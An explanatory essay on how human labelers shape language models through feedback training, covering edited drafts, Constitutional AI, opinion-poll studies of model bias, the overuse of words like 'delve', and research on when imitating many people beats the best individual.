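As Karpathy mentioned, labelers now often edit a language model's draft instead of starting from an empty page. Suppose a model drafts an answer of 300 tokens and the labeler rewrites 30 of them. Fine-tuning treats all 300 as the correct answer, so nine tenths of the text that the new model learns to imitate came from an older model. Keeping the other 270 tokens is also a judgment by the labeler, but a weaker one than writing them, because people often leave a passable sentence alone even if they would have written something quite different.

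Some labelers use chatbots without permission. Fortune reported in 2023 that crowd workers were handing their tasks to AI. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. A company spokeswoman said some had done so, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* article. It is hard to estimate how common this is because the people doing it have good reason to hide it.

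A labeler's unauthorized use of a chatbot is arguably worse for the company than synthetic data that the company produces on purpose. The Olmo team knew which models had written its answers and could filter them accordingly. A company that unknowingly buys a chatbot's answer from an expert can't do this. It will treat the answer as the expert's independent opinion, although it may have come from the model that the expert was supposed to correct.

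A language model can also rank answers in place of human labelers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In one version, Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022, the model applies written principles that people have chosen. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and that initial studies found it about as effective or better on benchmarks.

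Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Because these documents are public, outsiders can compare a chatbot's conduct with its developer's stated intentions. But the principles still need interpreting. Coyne argues that when a model assesses whether an answer is harmful, it draws on what it learned in pretraining about how people use the word "harmful". The people who wrote the pretraining text therefore influence how the model applies the principles that the company's staff chose. In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as one chosen to represent the public, selects the principles instead.

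It is then no longer obvious who the labeler is, and the most useful definition may be whoever decides that a response is good enough to train on. For an InstructGPT demonstration, this was usually the person who wrote it. For an edited draft, it is the editor. For most of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, it was the research team, which chose the prompts, the models that answered them and the filters, but couldn't have read all two million examples. By this definition, human judgment is still involved even when no person writes any of the answer. But it is the judgment of a few researchers about a large collection, so calling them "the average data labeler" would be misleading.

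### Whose judgment the answers carry

A company that overrules its labelers may be correcting a mistake or silencing people who deserved a say, depending on why it asked them. The philosopher Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree. Each role calls for recruiting different people and asking them different questions.

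| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Mostly noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Someone is probably mistaken |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of what the company is trying to measure |
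| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | A dispute to settle fairly |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT's labelers as extensions of OpenAI's researchers. The screening test supports this, as does the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In its early work on preference training, Anthropic came closer to treating labelers as evidence, because it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. Lodoen and Orchard give an agreement rate of 63 percent for that project, lower than InstructGPT's. People who apply their own standards should be expected to agree less, though the two projects differed in too many ways for a strict comparison.

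Confusion between the roles can spoil the data. InstructGPT's labelers had to judge whether answers were harmless, and Coyne objects that they couldn't know whether this meant harmless according to OpenAI, the public or themselves. Even the labelers who said that their instructions were clear could each have interpreted them differently, which might explain some of the disagreement in their rankings.

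Companies probably turned to specialist labelers for knowledge their own researchers lack. OpenAI's researchers can tell a physician how cautious a chatbot should sound, but most of them don't know whether a dose is correct. An answer about medication may therefore reflect a physician's judgment about the dose and the company's judgment about tone, warnings and when to refuse.

If labelers' judgments are meant as evidence of the right answer, having only one person judge each case gives up much of the accuracy that several could provide together. Suppose three physicians are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 90 percent of the time, because all three are right in 51 percent of cases and exactly two in another 38 percent. If all three secretly consult the same chatbot, their mistakes are no longer independent and the extra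 opinions add much less.

None of the labeling teams described here has authority in Coyne's sense, which requires a random or representative group and a company willing to accept its decisions. OpenAI chose its labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers, and the platforms recruit whoever applies and qualifies. This lack of authority matters most for political controversies, where Coyne thinks companies should seek binding input from the public. A company that presents its labelers as independent experts or representatives of the public, while keeping control of their verdicts, may appear to have passed on responsibility that it still bears.

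Mary's answer about running the government is a clear case of extension. She is not an expert on government, nobody chose her to represent Ohio, and she has to follow 100 pages of instructions. If the instructions work, averaging the answers of a thousand labelers like Mary would mostly recover the company's policy. Researchers have tried to measure whether the labelers' own politics and culture still influence the answers.

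These roles describe what a company wants from its labelers, and the trained model may do something else. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the standpoint of a model's creators from the behavior they intend and the behavior the model actually shows. They attribute the actual behavior to several layers, including the training text, the raters, the written specification, the business that deploys the model and the conversation itself. InstructGPT probably hedged about the pumpkin because the researchers' instructions shaped the labelers' rankings, yet the researchers listed the hedging among the model's mistakes.

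## Whose views and wording show up in the answers

Opinion questions are a good way to look for the labelers' influence on a model's answers. People who differ in age, income or country often answer a poll differently, whereas they may all give the same answer to a factual question. Researchers therefore ask a model poll questions and check which groups of people its answers most resemble.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

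The researcher shows the model a question with lettered options and records the probability it gives each letter as the next token. The researcher then leaves out any option to decline to answer, scales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compares them with the shares of people in each group who chose each option.

The comparison has to respect the order of the options, because "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". A common measure counts how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other:

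$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here *N* is the number of options, and *P<sub>k</sub>* and *Q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of the two distributions that fall on the first *k* options. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about drought. The table gives invented answers for two groups and three models.

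| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Similarity to farmers | Similarity to city dwellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| City dwellers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The running totals are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00 for model A and 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for the farmers. The differences add up to 0.6. Dividing by three gives 0.2, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.80. Model C scores higher with the farmers, even though model A clearly leans toward them and model C has no leaning, because a flat distribution is never very far from anyone's. A model's scores are therefore better for finding which group it is closest to than for measuring how close it is.

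### The studies of 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups in the US population. Every group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were.

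The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which the company had trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

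The later model was less similar than the earlier one to every group in the table, but the drop was smaller for liberals and the well-off. People often summarize this result as a shift toward liberal, wealthy and educated Americans, which leaves out the overall drop. Much of that drop probably came from overconfidence like model B's. The later model typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its answers implied an approval rating of over 99 percent for Joe Biden, which no real group of Democrats would produce.

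The groups whose opinions best match the answers of OpenAI's later models resemble InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and had degrees. Santurkar and colleagues warned against concluding that the labelers were the cause, since OpenAI hadn't disclosed who worked on its commercial models. Other results in their study also cast doubt on that conclusion. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models. People over 65 were almost absent from InstructGPT's labeling team and matched its successors poorly, but they were also a poor match for the base models, which no labeler had worked on. Even text-davinci-003 gave answers on religion that were closest to those of conservatives.

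*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries, using a different measure of similarity. The researchers put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to an Anthropic model. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans and 83.1 percent of Russians chose it. When the researchers asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of Russians.

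Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Anthropic's labelers were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, so their views may have added little to what the model had already learned from the English-language web. The study also compared whole countries, so a shift from the opinions of poorer Americans to those of richer ones would barely show in its results.

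### What newer models add

Researchers can now compare finished models with their own base models, which was rarely possible in 2023. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models, including 11 pairs of a base model and its finished version. The models rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, work emails for politeness and tweets for intimacy, rather than answering poll questions. The study compared their ratings of these texts with ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education were known.

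All the base models and most of the finished ones were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. The gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for finished models, so the leaning already existed after pretraining, and post-training roughly halved it. For most base models, the leaning shrank but remained when the researchers adjusted for the different number of raters in each group. When results were pooled across tasks, every model was also closest to people with a college degree, and gender made almost no difference.

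Age was the only trait on which post-training reversed the models' leaning. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most finished models were closest to the youngest. Young labelers could have caused this shift, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the rest of post-training.

Unlike in 2023, post-training made the models more similar to people in general, by 0.077 on the same scale. The difference in task may explain this, because people agree more about whether an email is polite than about who should be president.

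Newer models do not all lean the same way either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that a small Llama model's content moderation judgments were closest to those of men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, while a small Qwen model's were closest to those of younger men from Arab cultures. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who use the term "machine bias" to mean that models misrepresent people, but favor groups that vary arbitrarily with the model and the topic. According to the review in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), many studies have found left-leaning answers on particular policies, but there is too little evidence to conclude that models have a consistent political worldview. If models simply reproduced their labelers' outlook, the pattern would probably be more consistent.

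The newest tests use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also states its finding in its title. In October 2026, its researchers had Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and two smaller Claude models answer questions about motives in the roles of 200 different people. The labelers' demographics are unlikely to explain the excess of virtue, since malice exists in every age group and nationality. A more likely cause is that companies train their assistants to be decent, and some of this decency remains when an assistant plays somebody else.

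### Where the polls mislead

A chatbot's users read its written answers, not the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to D. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the written answer with the most probable letter in six finished models, using 414 of the questions from the American study. The two differed 66.2 percent of the time in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and 13.3 percent of the time in the 70-billion-parameter version.

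Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smaller model declined to answer about half the questions when it could write freely, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found that feedback-trained models rarely chose the option to refuse. Poll results can therefore include opinions that a model would never give users.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable letter was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they only told it to start with a letter. When they shuffled the options, the written answers usually changed less than the most probable letters did.

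A fixed list of options can also hide what a model would say at greater length. When Anthropic's 2023 model was asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chose "Depends on the situation" and added that as an AI it didn't make moral judgments, but the score includes only the choice.

The other half of the comparison also has a weakness, because demographic groups describe people crudely. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual raters' judgments, using 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more, because the model could learn that person's habits. The demographic details hardly improved its predictions for raters it had never seen.

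Three of the five collections of ratings in that experiment are the ones Occhipinti and colleagues used. The results are compatible, because groups can differ on average while individuals within them vary far more. So labelers' ages and nationalities are a poor basis for predicting their ratings. On some questions, even the group averages hardly differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each of a large set of everyday dilemmas, and their tendency to favor a given trait was much the same across nationalities, ages and genders.

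### "Delve" and other favorite words

A model's vocabulary could show the labelers' influence more directly than its opinions do, since it can be studied without asking the model for an opinion. After ChatGPT appeared, the word "delve" became far more common in medical papers, and readers began to treat it as a sign of machine writing. In April 2024, the *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern suggested that the word came from the labelers (summarized in Willison, 2024). AI companies send much of their feedback work to countries such as Nigeria, where many people speak excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary. If labelers there consider "delve" ordinary good style, they may favor answers that contain it, and the model will learn to use it.

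Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University tested parts of this explanation in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They searched 26.7 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed and identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more frequent in abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. They then checked a collection of texts from different countries' varieties of English and found no sign that any variety used the 21 words especially often.

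This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because the collection has only about a million words for most varieties. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words. At that rate, each sample would contain the word about once, which is too few to tell whether Nigerians use it twice as often as Britons.

The pair also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. They showed no significant preference for or against the other words.

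*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a clearer result. The base and finished versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the finished model's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 32 words that other researchers had described as typical of AI, 28 were more frequent in the finished model's text, so pretraining alone doesn't explain their overuse.

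Next, the researchers recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90 percent of them from Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the finished model favored, and the other had few. Participants chose the one with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. The preference is statistically reliable but tiny, and the researchers suggest that training on huge numbers of such choices could lead a model to use the words noticeably more often.

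The experiment supports the claim that human feedback encourages certain words, but not the claim about regional English, for two reasons. It had no comparison group of people from Britain or the United States, who might have had the same preference. The researchers had also removed every abstract that contained any of the best-known AI words, so the experiment didn't test "delve".

The result for "nuanced" counts against the simpler claim. Use of the word had increased more than that of any other, yet participants chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced". Recognition may again be the reason, but the researchers would need more data to show that.

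Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region, dialect or the job itself explains the preference. Labelers tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Labelers in a hurry may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality without reading closely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers' responses often don't express any real preference. If haste is the cause, the experiment may understate the effect, because the researchers paid about $15 an hour and threw out ratings made too quickly.

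### Changing only the feedback

A finished model's leaning, or a word it uses unusually often, can come from pretraining text, the labelers, the company's rules or the output of other models. Comparing the finished model with its base model separates the effect of pretraining from that of the other three sources, but not those three from each other, because post-training usually mixes them.

Some of the written principles used to train Anthropic's 2023 model encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Its answers still most resembled those of Americans and people in similar countries, so the principles clearly didn't outweigh everything else that shaped them. But without a version trained on different principles, nobody can say whether the principles had any effect.

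Measuring the labelers' influence requires training the same model on different people's judgments, as Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as roughly 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than White participants.

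The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from two contrasting groups, with a separate version for each group and the same number of ratings in each. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference | *p* |
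|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

So who gives the feedback matters, even when everything else stays the same. In each case, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly on a quality produced the model that scored better on it. The effects were limited to the quality being rated. For example, women's ratings of toxicity didn't significantly change a model's emotional awareness.

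But the differences are small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. When they replaced individual ratings with the majority's rating, the reduction was only 0.158, and when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed, it was 0.039. One limitation is that GPT-4o-mini judged the toxicity, and its judgments may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time.

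Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did not use real raters, which gave them more control. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, they took American poll questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, such as 200 questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. They fine-tuned three base models on reworded versions of some of these questions, varying the share of answers that came from one group from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

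On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers, even though matching it would have given the lowest fine-tuning loss. If Democrats supplied 70 percent of the answers, a model would side with Democrats in more than 70 percent of the cases where it sided with either party. This exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions left out of training, their answers shifted in the same direction but by less, and changed little once either party's share of the training answers passed 70 percent.

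The order and type of training also affected how long a leaning lasted. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers removed even an extreme leaning from Llama 3.1 8B. DPO on balanced answers left most of the leaning in place, and removing it required a clear majority of answers from the other side. With some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers restored the balance. Two companies could therefore hire the same labelers and end up with models that reflect them to different degrees.

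These models trained almost entirely on political questions, each answered with some group's most common view. Real labelers follow instructions, disagree with their own group and spend most of their time on other subjects, so their influence on a commercial model's politics is probably much weaker.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a leaning can pass from one model to another by using their Llama models as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. The training text contained no explicit opinion questions, but the smaller models still picked up the teachers' leanings. A model may therefore inherit its teacher's politics even if the developer removes every political question from the teacher's output. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned mostly from QwQ-32B's answers. If it has a political leaning, that leaning could have started with people who labeled data for Alibaba or with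 the web pages QwQ learned from, and researchers couldn't determine which by polling the finished model.

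## Whether imitating many people gives their average

The word "average" in Karpathy's phrase can mean several things. Suppose half of a company's labelers recommend two days in Amsterdam and half recommend six. The arithmetic mean is four days, but nobody recommended four, and a model trained on these answers would not learn to. It would output two about half the time and six the other half, as a labeler picked at random would. If slightly more labelers had written two than six, a model at a temperature near zero would nearly always output two, the most common answer.

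A model that answers like a randomly chosen labeler can have very different accuracy from one that gives the labelers' most common answer. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model that only imitates people can do better than every one of them.

### Why a plain mixture cannot beat its best member

Their setting has *k* experts, a word that here covers anyone who supplies answers, good or bad. Expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y*|*x*), and each question goes to an expert chosen at random. As in the example of the top sight in Paris, a model with the lowest possible loss reproduces the experts' combined mix of answers:

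$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A reward measures how good each answer is, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward of someone who answers according to *f*. Then

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

The equality holds because drawing an answer from the mixture is the same as picking an expert at random and taking that expert's answer. The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three labelers are right 80, 60 and 40 percent of the time, the model is right 60 percent of the time. In this setting Karpathy's phrase is literally correct, since the model is as accurate as the average labeler.

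The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that learns the mixture perfectly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested how close real fine-tuning comes to this ideal. They measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. For the Paris shares of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, this is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or about 0.45. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models tested typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After fine-tuning on enough people's responses, all four came close to the human rate. So fine-tuning can reproduce the spread of human answers, at least for short answers to survey questions.

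### How low temperature turns imitation into a vote

The result changes when the temperature is below 1. At temperature *τ*, the program that draws the tokens replaces each probability *p<sub>i</sub>* with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. The Paris shares become 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. At 0.1, the Eiffel Tower gets more than 99.9 percent. At temperatures close to zero, the model always gives the answer with the largest combined share, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote among the experts. It is more precisely a plurality vote, because the winning answer may have less than half of the total.

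They illustrate the benefit with two experts who each give the right answer 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, one always gives wrong answer A and the other always gives wrong answer B. The mixture of their answers is 40 percent right, 30 percent A and 30 percent B. At temperature 1, a model trained on this mixture is right 40 percent of the time, no better than either expert, but near zero it is always right. A model trained on just one of these experts would always be wrong near zero, so the improvement depends on combining them.

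Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert exactly when always choosing the most common answer would. This can happen even with a single expert. For example, a tired labeler might know the answers to a four-option test but pick at random 40 percent of the time. They would be right 70 percent of the time and choose each wrong option 10 percent of the time, so a model trained on enough of their answers can avoid all these mistakes at low temperature.

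The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the same reasoning to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered judges choosing between two options. If the judges' verdicts are independent and each judge has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right in about 98 percent of cases.

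If 60 percent of the writers share one misconception and the other 40 percent give the right answer, lowering the temperature makes the model wrong more often. It is wrong 60 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 69 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1. Adding more writers from the same population doesn't help, because the share with the misconception stays the same.

Labelers who are right 60 percent of the time on average can produce a very good model or a mediocre one, so their average accuracy can't predict the model's. If six in ten labelers answer each question correctly, a majority vote gets every question right. If all of them know the answer to six questions in ten and make the same mistake on the rest, the vote gets only 60 percent right.

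### Learning chess from weaker players

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure players' skill and a computer can evaluate each move. Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, and nobody gave them the rules. One model learned only from the games of players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

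At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The researchers also checked where the low temperature helped the weakest players' model. By Stockfish's estimate, the model's average chance of winning rose only from 37.8 percent at temperature 1 to 40.0 percent at the low temperature, but the gain exceeded five points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. This fits the idea of a vote, because a weak player often plays sensibly for a while and then ruins the game with one blunder. If other weak players blunder in different positions, the sensible move still has the most support in the position where that player went wrong.

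Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed to improve on its players because their moves were less diverse. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they measured how much the players' next moves varied. The moves varied most in games of players rated up to 1000 and least in games of players rated up to 1500. In their view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 may all lack some understanding that 2000 players have, which a vote among them can't supply.

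This explanation is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it, and their training games differed in the players' skill as well as in variety. A better test would vary the diversity of the moves while keeping the players' ratings the same. The researchers did something similar in a simulation with five artificial experts, where sampling at low temperature beat the best expert when the experts' errors were diverse enough.

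Another project found the same effect in chess. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine models that imitate Lichess players at ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each model plays better than the players it learned from, and the researchers compare the weakest model to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes average out.

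But Maia still makes many human mistakes. Even when a person commits a terrible blunder, the model predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position, it predicts a tempting but wrong pawn move for players rated below about 1500. A vote among players removes only their individual mistakes, and many chess mistakes are shared.

### Errors that many writers share

People can make the same mistakes without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes that people can share, including evidence, a language or method, and distracting conditions such as noise. Labelers who have never met may open the same search result, work under the same time limit and follow the same instructions. If a rule in those instructions is mistaken, careful labelers will all follow it, and voting among them will not correct it.

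An error that is common among the public may be uncommon among the people whose text a model learns from. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four language models 50 statements from a book of psychological myths, such as that people are either left-brained or right-brained. The models endorsed between 8 and 24 percent of the myths, while people in two comparison sets of human results believed 63 and 51 percent. A model that gave the majority answer of the general public would have endorsed many more.

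Koopman and Zuccon say the cause is hard to determine. One possibility is that people who write about these myths often do so to debunk them, while the many who believe them never write about them. Post-training may also have taught the models to prefer the correct answer, as it apparently did for InstructGPT. The popular beliefs were still in the models, though. When the researchers had each model write a passage supporting a myth and then gave it that passage as information, one Llama model endorsed 65 percent of the myths. The wording of a question can therefore change whether a model gives the popular answer or the correct one.

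Shared errors are a particular concern when a few language models replace many human writers, as they did in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

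Voting among models works much better in mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the probability that all *M* models in a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]$$

Here *p* is the models' accuracy on a question, which varies with its difficulty, and *s* is the probability that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. If four models are each right 60 percent of the time, *s* is one half, and all questions are equally hard, the models all give the most tempting wrong answer 0.16 percent of the time. If they instead all fail on the same 40 percent of questions, they do so 2.5 percent of the time, about 16 times as often.

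In Liu's tests this never happened on problems from a mathematics competition, where wrong answers were scattered, but it happened on 3 percent of graduate-level science questions. These results come from votes between finished models, but a new model trained on their answers would have the same problem at low temperature, because the wrong answer they share would also be the most common answer in its training data.

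### Finding and combining specialists

Voting is one way a model can outperform the people it imitates. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and describe two other ways in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. In skill selection, the model answers each question like the people who know that subject. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

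They tested all three with made-up facts, so that nothing the models had learned in pretraining could help. For denoising, they simulated 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the experts' writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but scored close to the experts' 20 percent at temperature 1.

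A vote can find the right answer even when each expert is usually wrong, as long as the wrong votes are split. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong names, none of which got 20 votes. On a yes-or-no question, all 80 would have given the same wrong answer, and it would have won.

Selection, where people mostly answer questions in fields they know, can make a model more accurate overall than any of the people it imitates, even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 30 percent of medical ones, and a physician the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 60 percent of the time. If each writes 80 percent of the answers in their own field and 20 percent in the other, a model that imitates the mixture is right on 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of questions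 in each field. If each wrote half the answers in both fields, the model would be right on 60 percent.

Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that imitates two experts can outperform both only if the one who is better on a subject also tends to write more about it. In their simulation, experts knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

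Companies select for expertise when they send legal questions to lawyers, or tell labelers to skip questions they aren't qualified to judge. Writing on the web is only partly selected this way. Probably few people without training write about the details of bankruptcy law, but many write about diets. Selection should therefore work better for bankruptcy law than for diets, even though both have real specialists.

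Combining different experts' knowledge proved harder. In this test, one expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay and another which award that writer had won, and the model had to name the award won by the film's screenwriter. A small Llama model learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60 percent right when it first wrote down the name of the person linking the two facts, since it then only had to recall one fact at a time.

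None of the three involves discovering something new. Abreu and colleagues leave discovery out of their taxonomy, and Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks come instead from a program that rewards correct answers, whether or not any labeler would have given them.

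### Voting on a long answer

So far, each answer has been a single choice, such as a name. A longer answer has many tokens, and temperature applies to each one separately. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as favoring the most probable whole answer.

A model that writes one character at a time at low temperature may not give the most common human answer. Suppose that in a chess position, 40 percent of players move the rook to one particular square, while 60 percent move a knight, split evenly among three squares. The rook move is the most common. But chess notation writes the piece first, as R for rook or N for knight, so the model will write N because more of the players' moves start with it. It then has to complete a knight move that only 20 percent of players would have chosen.

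The problem can affect reasoning too. In an example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time, although planning leads to the right answer more often. At a temperature of 0.25, it starts by guessing about 84% of the time. So the model may imitate hasty labelers because more of them begin in the same way, even if careful labelers are right more often.

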